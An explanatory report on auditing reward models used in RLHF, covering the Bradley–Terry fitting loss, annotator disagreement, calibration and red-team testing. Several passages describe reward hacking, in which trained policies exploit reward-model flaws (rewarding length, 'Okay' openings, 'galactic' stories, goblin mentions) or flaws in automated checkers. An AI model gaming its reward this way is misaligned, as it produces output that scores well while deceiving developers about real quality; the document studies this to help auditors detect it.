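# Auditing reward models: the fitting loss, annotator disagreement and red-team tests

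## What a reward model is and what an audit of one looks for

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how people would judge that response. Developers use reward models to train language models because training requires far more judgements than people could supply. Even the modest training run in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) needed scores for 512 responses at each of 200 steps, about 100,000 in all. Because the reward model stands in for human judges, its mistakes shape what the language model learns to produce. An audit is an attempt to find those mistakes, and the design choices behind them, before they do harm.

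### RLHF in three steps

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which took its present form in 2017. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy, which is the language model that writes the responses.

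Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" and the language model writes two responses. Response A reads "Ten minutes." Response B reads "Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one, counting from when the water boils."

In the first step, an annotator, a person who labels responses, reads both and marks B as better. The two responses and the label make up a preference pair. Annotators could instead score each response out of ten, but Casper and colleagues note that people find this harder and calibrate their scores poorly. Comparisons don't record strength of preference, though, so an annotator who barely favours B leaves the same record as one who finds A useless.

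In the second step, the developer fits the reward model to a large collection of such pairs by adjusting its parameters to reduce a fitting loss. This loss is high when the rejected response outscores the chosen one and low when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. The usual loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers B to A is a logistic function of B's score minus A's. If the fitted model gives B a score of 1.5 and A a score of 0.3, the reward gap of 1.2 corresponds to a 77% predicted chance that an annotator picks B. Adding ten to every score would not change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the gap.

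Annotators are no longer involved in the third step. The policy writes a group of new responses to the egg prompt, and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm that Baldo and colleagues use then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If four responses score 1.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.8, so the best gets an upward push of 0.7 and the worst a downward push of 0.5. Over many prompts, the policy learns to write more like B. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting policy. Casper and colleagues report that without one, language models often end up writing nonsense.

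### How a small scoring error grows

People tend to choose longer responses. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how a team at Amazon trained a language model, reports that chosen responses were longer on average than rejected ones in all three public preference datasets it compared. In one dataset, chosen responses averaged 1,055 tokens (word fragments) and rejected ones 624. The longer response is often more helpful, but a reward model fitted to such data can learn to reward length itself.

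Another response to the egg question, C, might run to 400 words, include a short history of the egg timer, and wrongly advise that three minutes gives a firm yolk. A reward model with a built-in bonus for length might score it 2.1, above B. This is misspecification, a mismatch between what a reward model scores highly and what its developers meant it to score highly.

A reward model's scores can fail to match what people want because of the model's form. Casper and colleagues argue that a single scoring function may be unable to express one person's wishes, which change and depend on context, let alone those of many people who disagree. The model can also generalise wrongly, because many scoring rules fit the same labels. For example, a rule that rewards length may fit them nearly as well as one that rewards helpfulness, even when every label is correct.

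The mistake about C barely lowers accuracy on a test set of ordinary pairs, because an ordinary policy seldom writes anything like C. During training, however, C scores above the average of its group, so each update makes similar responses more common. An error that affected one response in a thousand can eventually affect most of them. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy's reward score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stagnates or falls.

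To see this happen, an experimenter needs a second measure of quality to treat as the truth, called the gold reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set up the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the gold reward instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which were used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked both scores. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

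For best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest reward, the gold reward followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, and d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the initial one. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance.

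Some of the shortfall would occur even if the reward model had no particular flaw. Suppose each score equals the gold reward plus unrelated random noise. Picking the highest scores then favors lucky noise as well as real quality, and the real share of the improvement equals the variance of the gold reward divided by the variance of the scores. If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, a fifth of the apparent improvement is illusory. But with well-behaved noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the scores and never fall. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, and concluded that the noise must be less well-behaved or that there was some other failure. A systematic error, such as a bonus for length, would be consistent with this result.

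More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the permitted divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Where data is the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the achievable gain by only about a quarter. Both experiments simplify the problem by using a single model to supply all the labels, so there is always one right ranking to recover. An audit can't assume that such a ranking exists when the labels come from human annotators.

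The same pattern appears in training for real tasks. Baldo and colleagues trained one policy as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists, and another to write short stories. In both cases the reward score rose steadily while quality on an external benchmark peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories. The share of counselling replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A person checking scores one at a time would have had little reason to object, since a single reply that opens with "Okay" does no harm.

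OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal favoured outputs containing the creature words over outputs to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but the habit also spread to responses where users had not selected the personality. Users had complained about the model's manner after a release in November 2025, and by the time OpenAI found the cause, a later model was already in training. OpenAI describes the source only as a "reward signal", which need not have been a model fitted to human preferences, so the case is better evidence about how rewards amplify a habit than about preference reward models in particular.

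### Where developers use reward models in 2026

Reward models no longer supply most of the reward in this kind of training, as they once did. In mathematics and code, programs now score answers by comparing them with a known solution or by running tests. Baldo and colleagues describe such verifiable rewards as the standard because they withstand much longer optimisation. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that a policy can also hack these rewards by exploiting flaws in the checking procedure.

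Most writing, advice and conversation has no such check. For some of it, developers use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A language model judges the response on each criterion, and the verdicts are combined into one score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this arrangement as depending heavily on the quality of the judge. A rubric for the egg question might ask whether the response gives a correct time and whether it distinguishes soft yolks from firm ones. *JudgmentBench* (2026) counts rubrics and preferences as the two dominant kinds of feedback where no verifiable reward exists. Baldo and colleagues argue for keeping preferences because a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-based reward models apply broadly but can be opaque, whereas verifiable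 rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check.

In their published training recipe, Chang and colleagues put mathematics and code first and RLHF last, specifically to shorten the time during which the policy could game the reward. They also kept complicated instructions and agent tasks out of the RLHF stage because the reward model could not score them reliably. The reward model was useful within those limits. The policy's win rate on creative-writing prompts, judged by another language model, rose from 38.6% to 53.0%.

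NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) combines 21 training environments, including mathematics, code and safety, with a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out an assessment instead of only giving a number. NVIDIA trained it on human preferences and used it alongside the other environments and in a separate RLHF stage at the end. An earlier report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), explains the switch from Bradley–Terry reward models by saying that generative ones generalise better and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional scalar reward models and uses the policy itself as the judge, guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations. An auditor of that system would have to examine the rubrics and the judge, since there is no separate scorer to test.

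Preference reward models thus survive mainly in open-ended work, where nobody can look up the right score.

### What an audit should examine

Casper and colleagues end their survey by listing details that developers using RLHF should disclose, from how they select annotators to how they plan to correct failures after release. Two of these details concern the reward model.

Casper and colleagues ask for the loss used to fit the reward model and for how the developer modelled disagreement, "e.g., as noise", because this helps an outsider analyse the degree of misspecification. In the egg example, a score gap of 1.2 predicts that annotators will pick B 77% of the time. This could be because everyone prefers B but sometimes slips, or because about three quarters prefer B and the rest firmly want the two-word answer. The scores are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether B is the better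 response for everyone. This question comes up often. Casper and colleagues cite three projects in which agreement among annotators, or between annotators and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%.

The other entry is a report on how the developer evaluated the reward model and what the evaluation found. It should include red-teaming, which for a reward model means searching for responses that it scores wrongly. The stated purpose is to reveal possible problems from a misaligned reward model. Such a search should find responses like Response C, which a routine test would probably miss. Casper and colleagues justify each entry in a single line and leave the details to later work, so they say what to ask for but very little about what a good answer would look like.

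Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, observed that developers had seldom released reward models or evaluated them rigorously, while finished language models faced heavy scrutiny inside companies and at public events where volunteers tried to break them. They added that an outsider can attack a closed chatbot by using it. Outsiders have no such access to a private reward model, and its owner may use it again to train the next model.

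That complaint is somewhat weaker now, because anyone can test the reward model that Chang and colleagues used, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports its reward model's results on two public benchmarks. But the counselling reward model of Baldo and colleagues is proprietary, and a benchmark result doesn't fully meet either request.

Anyone auditing a reward model faces two disputes. The first is over what disagreement between annotators means. Lambert and colleagues asked whether developers treat it as noise or as a signal. If it is noise, a good reward model should average it away, but if it reflects real differences between people, averaging destroys information that the audit ought to protect.

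The second dispute is over whether to test a reward model before or after a policy trains on it. Lambert and colleagues wrote that, in ordinary practice, a reward model counts as good when it is good for the downstream task, which nobody can know until a policy has trained on it. Casper and colleagues explain that developers fall back on this indirect test because the true reward is usually unknown. They add that the test is expensive, that its result depends on incidental choices in policy training, and that it relies on human approval, which also shaped the reward model, so it may miss the reward model's errors. *HERALD* (2026) instead tests rewards before any policy training. For models that search and cite sources, it checks whether the reward ranks a deliberate violation of the task's rules above a compliant response. This check needs explicit rules, which a reward model fitted to preferences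 doesn't have. The harder question is whether a test made in advance can predict what a policy will later exploit.

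## What the fitting loss assumes and which errors it can cause

The fitting loss determines what a reward model learns from a preference label, including how much it learns from a wrong label. Most developers use the same loss or a close variant. Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response, but almost everyone keeps only which response was chosen and which was rejected before fitting.

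### From a model of choice to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model gives every response a positive strength. The chance that an annotator picks a response over another equals its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is e raised to its score r, the chance that an annotator prefers B to A is

P(B over A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^r(B) gives the second form, which is the logistic function, or sigmoid, of the reward gap. The sigmoid is usually written σ.

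Fitting means looking for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for the highest probability into a search for the lowest loss. Each pair then contributes

loss = −log σ(g)

where g is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The slope of this curve sets how hard training pushes the two scores apart. The push equals 1 − σ(g), the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator did not make.

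| Gap in favour of the chosen response | Predicted chance of the recorded choice | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 2.127 | 0.881 |

If the model's scores contradict a pair's label by 2, the loss gives that pair a gradient more than seven times as large as if they agreed with the label by 2. The labels that contradict the model most therefore influence it most, whether they are misclicks or sincere minority views. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) lists sensitivity to noisy data among the weaknesses of the Bradley–Terry model for this kind of fitting.

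The push also never reaches zero, so if every label on a certain kind of pair favors the same kind of response, training keeps widening the gap for as long as it runs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the same tendency to overfit unanimous preferences in methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

When annotators disagree, the gap g stops widening. If a share p of them prefers B, the average push on the gap is p − σ(g), which is zero when the predicted chance σ(g) equals p. A 77% share for B in the egg question therefore corresponds to a gap of 1.2, whatever the reasons of the other 23%.

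Because each response has a single score, the gaps between scores must add up. If B beats A by 1.2 and a response D beats B by 0.6, the model has to predict that D beats A by 1.8, which means people prefer D 86% of the time. Real preferences can break this rule. Raheja and Pochhi describe a cycle in which people prefer one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, because a different quality matters in each comparison. If 70% of annotators agree with each step of such a cycle, the loss is lowest when all three responses have the same score, so the model predicts 50% for every pair, however much data it is trained on.

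### What the loss leaves undetermined

The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) writes this constant as C(x), which can take any value for each prompt x.

The constant does no harm in best-of-n sampling, which compares responses to one prompt, or in training that subtracts the average score of a group of such responses. It matters when someone compares scores across prompts. For example, a rule that blocks every response scoring below zero would be arbitrarily strict on some prompts and lax on others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single score has no meaning as a probability, and that uses such as safety gating need a further calibration step. Eisenstein and colleagues ran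 into the problem when they combined several reward models, because the median of five scores means little if each model has its own constant.

Comparisons between responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) found that such comparisons also produced better reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were very similar. But a gold reward model supplied the labels, and a person might find it hard to compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as one about eggs and one about tax.

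The loss also does not constrain scores for kinds of response that the data lacks. Developers usually have about half as many comparisons as responses, because each response appears in only one pair. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models from 1.7 million comparisons. That is enough to estimate each language model's score directly, whereas a reward model has to infer nearly all of its scores from features that responses share. If no pair contains a 400-word answer like Response C, the score for Response C depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

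Eisenstein and colleagues measured how far such extrapolations can differ. For each task and model size, they took five pretrained networks that differed only in random seed and fine-tuned each one five times on the same data, producing 25 reward models. These had similar accuracies on held-out data, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points depending on the task and model size. Yet when two models from different pretrained networks each picked the best of 16 new responses, their choices differed more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. Using larger models did not eliminate the disagreement. Training a policy against one of the models made it worse, because the policy moved towards responses whose rewards the data had not constrained.

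### Why the scale depends on assumed noise

Sun and colleagues set out the assumptions under which the Bradley–Terry formula describes annotators. They assume that each response has one fixed utility, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and picks the one with the higher total. They also assume that the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, which is the same for every prompt and every pair. A normal distribution would instead give the psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model, which has a slightly different curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a model in which each score is uncertain.

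If the annotator noise has scale s instead of the standard scale of 1, the chance of preferring B over A becomes σ((u(B) − u(A))/s), where u is utility. The fitted reward gap therefore equals the difference in utility divided by s, which is the difference in units of annotator noise.

This becomes a problem when the noise varies. Suppose careful annotators label medical prompts, and hurried annotators, whose labels have twice the noise, label cooking prompts. A difference of 2.4 units of utility then becomes a score gap of 2.4 on the medical prompts and 1.2 on the cooking prompts. A policy trained on the raw scores would have twice as much incentive to improve its medical answers as its cooking answers, though the improvement is worth the same in both cases.

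Adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, because they depend only on differences between scores. Raheja and Pochhi call the reward "scale-free" for this reason, but multiplying the scores does change the predictions. Doubling the scores of the egg responses would raise the predicted chance that B wins from 77% to 92%.

Large gaps are also the hardest to estimate accurately. Near a tie, an error of one percentage point in the predicted chance corresponds to an error of 0.04 in the gap. At a gap of 4, where the predicted chance is 98%, the same error corresponds to about 0.57. Sun and colleagues prove that the fitted gaps approach the true ones as data accumulates, but their bound weakens as the gaps grow, and they advise comparing responses that are fairly close in quality.

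### What the main variants change

Eisenstein and colleagues removed the arbitrary constants by adding a small penalty on the square of the pair's summed scores, which centres each pair on zero without changing the gap between its scores. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) instead penalised the square of every score. This penalty also shrinks the gap, because the sum of two squared scores equals half the square of their sum plus half the square of their gap. With a weight of 0.1 on the squared scores, a pair on which all annotators agree would settle at a gap of about 1.6, and the model would predict 84% agreement.

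Other variants restore the strength of preference that the standard loss discards. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators mark the better response as slightly better, better or much better, and coded these as m = 1, 2 or 3. They compared two ways of using m:

margin loss = −log σ(g − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(g)

In the margin loss, a "much better" pair with a gap of 2 gets the push that an ordinary pair would get at −1. That push is 0.731, whereas an ordinary pair with a gap of 2 gets 0.119. With margins, the usual formula no longer converts gaps into correct probabilities. If 77% of annotators prefer one response and every label carries a margin of 1, the gap settles near 1.9, which the formula converts to 87%. *Act-Adaptive Margin* varies the margin from pair to pair, on the ground that the distance between chosen and rejected responses varies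 widely in role-play dialogue.

The scaled loss treats a "much better" pair as if it appeared in the data three times, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with slight ones. Suppose that across many similar pairs, 60% of labels slightly favour one style and 40% strongly favour another. The standard loss ranks the majority's style first, but the scaled loss ranks the minority's style first because it gives the minority twice the majority's total weight. Some developers may want this, but they should choose it deliberately.

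Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε instead of certainty:

smoothed loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(g) − ε log σ(−g)

With ε = 0.1, the loss pushes the gap back down once it exceeds 2.2, so unanimous labels can no longer increase it without limit. This loss assumes that labels are wrong equally often everywhere. Of the losses that Raheja and Pochhi describe for direct policy training, the squared loss pulls the gap back towards a fixed target, and the hinge loss stops increasing the gap once it reaches one.

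Regression fits the scores to ratings instead of pairwise choices, usually by minimising the squared error. Ratings fix both the constant and the scale of the scores, provided annotators use the rating scale consistently. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that a model that predicts ratings accurately also predicts pairwise choices accurately if those choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so if both scores are within 0.2 of the truth, the gap between them is off by at most 0.4 and the predicted chance by at most 10 percentage points. Accurate pairwise predictions don't imply accurate ratings, because adding a constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. However, ratings are coarser than pairwise choices. Wang and colleagues found that when annotators gave two responses the same helpfulness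 rating, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues could compare these losses fairly because they had ratings and preferences for the same responses. On a public benchmark of comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter model was 91.5% accurate with either the standard loss or the margin, 92.7% with scaling and 93.0% with regression on helpfulness. Starting the scaled version from the regression model raised its accuracy to 93.7%, so the starting point mattered about as much as the loss. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA kept the scaled loss for its conventional reward models.

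### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs to predict probabilities. Developers use the model to find better responses, and applying the same increasing function to every score doesn't change which response is best. The model should therefore only need to rank responses correctly. On this view, training with the Bradley–Terry loss is a harder problem than necessary, because it involves fitting correct probabilities as well as the correct order.

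A proposed alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss is an ordinary classifier that looks at each response separately and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison. The classifier's raw output, before conversion to a probability, is the reward. This score reflects how often a response would beat a randomly drawn opponent, which is close to what voting theorists call a Borda count. Developers can then use standard tools such as decision trees, which do not fit easily into the Bradley–Terry loss's paired structure.

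Labels are noisy, so a model that agrees with annotators does not necessarily get the true order right. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are more often right when the true difference is larger, and prove that a model which agrees with nearly all labels must then get most of the true order right. The conditions are strict. With one choice of constants, the model must agree with 99.75% of labels, and annotators must be right at least 97% of the time on all but a small share of pairs. The theorem then guarantees that the model orders 75% of pairs correctly, minus that share. The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues agreed with only 66% to 71% of held-out labels on summaries and dialogue. A classifier may still learn the right order from such labels, because errors in both directions partly cancel, but the theorem does not prove this.

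The experiments are stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 configurations across six language models and two datasets of prompts, with gold reward models as annotators. They scored each reward model by the gold reward it reached with best-of-500 sampling. Classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, and their scores fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. This result favours classifiers for human preference data, where disagreement is common.

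Best-of-500 sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it could not have revealed harm from distorting their size. Sun and colleagues chose it partly because training a separate policy for each configuration would have taken too many resources. They claim only that order is enough in settings such as sampling-based optimisation.

Policy training does use the size of the scores. The four scores from the previous section, 1.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, average 0.8. The second response is just above that average, so training makes it slightly more likely. Cubing every score keeps the order the same but changes the scores to 3.38, 0.73, 0.13 and 0.03, with an average of 1.06. Training then makes the second response less likely, because its score is now below the average.

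The effect of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy also depends on the scale of the rewards. Raheja and Pochhi give the standard result that the ideal policy under such a penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), up to a normalising constant, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, a reward gap of 1.2 multiplies the odds of B against A by 11. Doubling the scores raises that factor to about 120, the same effect as halving β. The developer can easily undo a uniform doubling by adjusting β, but not a distortion that stretches some gaps and shrinks others.

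Wen and colleagues fitted ten reward models to data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the gold reward for the others. Accuracy, which depends only on how a model orders responses, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with the outcome of reinforcement learning. The lower figure is some indirect evidence that the size of reward differences matters in reinforcement learning, though Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to best-of-n sampling being more local and stable.

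### Close pairs and the gap between empirical and expected loss

Most pairs carry a single label, so a pair that would split annotators 55 to 45 looks the same in the data as one on which all would agree. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, a paper at the AAAI conference, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) examine how this affects the loss. Their expected loss weights the two possible choices by their probabilities, p and 1 − p, while the empirical loss, which developers actually minimise, puts all the weight on the recorded choice. Measuring p directly would be expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 labels for an evenly split pair.

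They derive a formula for the mean squared difference between the two losses:

[Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²] × E(g²)

Here E is the average over the dataset and Var is the variance. They conclude that the empirical loss is closer to the expected loss when preferences are stronger on average and more uniform in strength. They therefore fit one reward model to all the data, rank the pairs by the size of their reward gap, and fit another model only to the pairs with the largest gaps.

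The derivation is less sound than the conclusion. The formula multiplies two averages as though p and g were independent, but Lin and colleagues take p from the reward model's own scores, so p is σ(g). For a single pair, the two losses then differ by g(1 − σ(g)), which is zero at a tie, peaks at 0.28 near a gap of 1.3, and falls to 0.07 at a gap of 4. Close pairs therefore distort the value of the loss very little, but they do distort its gradient. On a tied pair, the expected gradient is zero, while the single label gives a gradient of size 0.5. At a gap of 4, the discrepancy is only 0.02. This error is random and tends to cancel over many similar pairs, so close pairs make fitting noisier without biasing it.

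The filter did work in their experiments. They trained policies from three open models on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, with GPT-4 as the judge. Using the best 60% of the data raised one policy's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses from 80.1% to 89.8%. The other two policies did best with 40% and 50% of the data, gaining 5 and 11 points. These are each policy's best results among several filtering levels. Lin and colleagues put the best trade-off at 50% to 60%, and thought that stricter filtering could leave preferences that were too simple.

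GPT-4 also judged 512 pairs twelve times each. It agreed with the original label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. The small-gap pairs may contain more mistakes or more questions on which reasonable people differ, and the filter removes both kinds.

Lin and colleagues report that filtering also improved "calibrated accuracy", while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Their measure averages the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. It can rise just because the gaps between reward scores have widened, so it does not show that the predicted probabilities match how often annotators choose each response.

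### What an auditor should request and check

An auditor needs the loss as a formula, with the values of any margins, weights or smoothing constants, because "trained with a Bradley–Terry loss" could mean that each annotator's choice counts once or that a strong preference counts three times. The auditor should also ask about regularisers, because a penalty on the sum of two scores leaves a different gap between them than a penalty on their squares does. The request should include the network from which fitting started.

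The developer should also list every pair that it removed and the rule for removing it, because filtering can hide a lot of disagreement. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels for most pairs and based each preference on the three most similar. They then dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three were far apart, and the 22% of samples where the average was zero. A standard measure of agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Wang and colleagues document all this openly, but a reward model fitted to the filtered data has been trained on very few contested pairs, so there is reason to doubt its confidence on such pairs.

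Training and held-out loss can be compared with known reference points. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.693. If annotators would split 77 to 23 on every pair, no model can get below about 0.539 on new labels, so a training loss well under that figure means the model has memorised individual labels. Held-out loss also reveals errors of scale that accuracy misses. In this example, doubling every score raises the loss from 0.539 to 0.639 but doesn't change accuracy.

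Checking a model's calibration shows where such errors lie. When a calibrated model predicts a 77% chance, it is right about 77% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measure miscalibration by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the differences between each bin's average prediction and its observed frequency. Among reward models on a public benchmark, they found that calibration correlated strongly, but not perfectly, with accuracy. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, perhaps because one small slip can ruin an otherwise good answer.

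An average can hide a dangerous error. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test pairs have gaps above 4, where the model predicts at least 98%, but it is right on only 80% of them. Those pairs add only about 0.9 percentage points to the average error, yet large gaps are where a policy has most to gain. The auditor should therefore ask for predicted and observed frequencies at each gap size, with the number of pairs in each bin, and compute them on held-out data that the developer has not filtered.

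Papers should also disclose any rescaling of the gaps. *WildReward* (2026) reports an average calibration error below 3% for its reward model, but only after converting each gap g into a confidence σ(a·g + b), with a and b fitted on half of the test data. This result supports using the gap to flag uncertain comparisons, but it does not show that the raw gaps, which policy training uses, are the right size. The fitted values would help to settle that, because a should be close to 1 and b close to 0 if the raw gaps already follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

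## The view that disagreement is noise

People who treat disagreement as noise hold that a pair of responses usually has a right ranking, which most annotators would agree on if they were rested, informed and paying attention. On this view, labels that differ from the right ranking are mistakes, and a good reward model should recover the ranking despite them.

### How people who agree come to give different labels

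Many labelling mistakes have nothing to do with an annotator's values. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, list fatigue, inattention and lack of expertise among the causes. An annotator comparing answers about cooking eggs might click the wrong button, take "better" to mean "shorter", or not know how long a yolk takes to set. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes cleaning a large preference dataset, reports that people labelling alone did worse than people working with language models, particularly on objective tasks.

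The clearest sign of noise is that people disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of responses and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Close comparisons were the least stable. Participants repeated their choice in 58.6% of cases where they had first called one response slightly better, and in 73.9% where they had called it much better.

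Few people change their values in three days. If each answer independently departs from a person's settled preference 20% of the time, two answers to the same question will agree 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical preferences and the same error rate would also agree 68% of the time, which is within the 63% to 77% range that Casper and colleagues cite for agreement in three projects, so such rates can occur without any difference in values. However, the sample was small, and some participants may only have moved from a slight preference to none, since they could also answer "about the same".

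*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that annotators often fail to notice when someone changes their answer. Fifty participants chose between responses and then justified their choices. On four trials each, the justification page showed the rejected response as their choice, and participants noticed in only 9% of these 200 trials. Many of the choices may have been weakly held, though some participants may have trusted the page. Wu doesn't conclude that the errors are random. If wording and display shape preferences, the errors will be systematic, and averaging won't remove them.

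Cleaner labels also seem to produce better reward models. Wang and colleagues report that 70-billion-parameter models each fitted to one of three older datasets scored at most 60% on a benchmark's hard chat comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. A model fitted to their own more carefully collected ratings scored above 80%. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so label noise may not explain the whole gap.

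### Three explanations of a 70–30 split

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B to some prompt, and 70 prefer A.

If 70% of annotators prefer response A and 30% prefer response B, one explanation is that all of them think A is somewhat better, but each judgement includes random logistic noise. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a reward gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

Another is that annotators share one view but misclicks also flip 10% of the labels at random. If p is the share that would prefer A without the flips, the observed share is

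0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Setting this equal to 0.7 gives p = 0.75, so the gap is ln(75/25), or about 1.10.

Alternatively, 70 people may firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B, with nobody making a mistake. Fitting the usual loss still gives a gap of 0.85, because the loss depends only on the counts. But the right gap would be large and positive for the 70 and large and negative for the 30, so the fitted gap describes neither group. Which group an annotator belongs to is hidden context, meaning information that affects the label but isn't given to the reward model.

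The pairwise data are identical in all three cases, and each explanation makes them equally probable. Collecting one label each from another thousand annotators would not help to choose between them. The gap therefore depends on what the developer assumes:

| Assumed flip rate | Share preferring A without flips | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 20% | 83% | 1.61 |
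| 30% | 100% | No finite value |

A developer who assumes a flip rate of 30% would conclude that everyone really prefers A.

The Bradley–Terry formula can describe lasting differences between people as well as momentary slips. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, each annotator's answer is fixed, and the randomness comes from which annotator answers. Someone who holds the noise view must therefore also assume that the noise is new each time a person judges a pair.

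### What the noise models do to the scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those answers are right by chance, so the flip rate is 5%. They reasoned that people make some mistakes however obvious the better option is, whereas the Bradley–Terry error rate falls towards zero as the gap grows. The predicted chance of preferring A becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(g), which never exceeds 95%, and the gap in the 70–30 example becomes 0.96.

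This change also limits the influence of surprising labels. When the model scores the rejected option 4 points above the chosen one, the gradient with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of 0.98 under the usual loss but only 0.24 under the modified loss. This helps if the label was a mistake, but it discounts a sincere minority view just as much. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that Christiano and colleagues did not say how they chose the 10% rate, and estimates the rate from data instead.

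*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a loss that corrects for a known flip rate ε. It presents the formula for training a policy directly on preferences, but the same algebra works for a reward model:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

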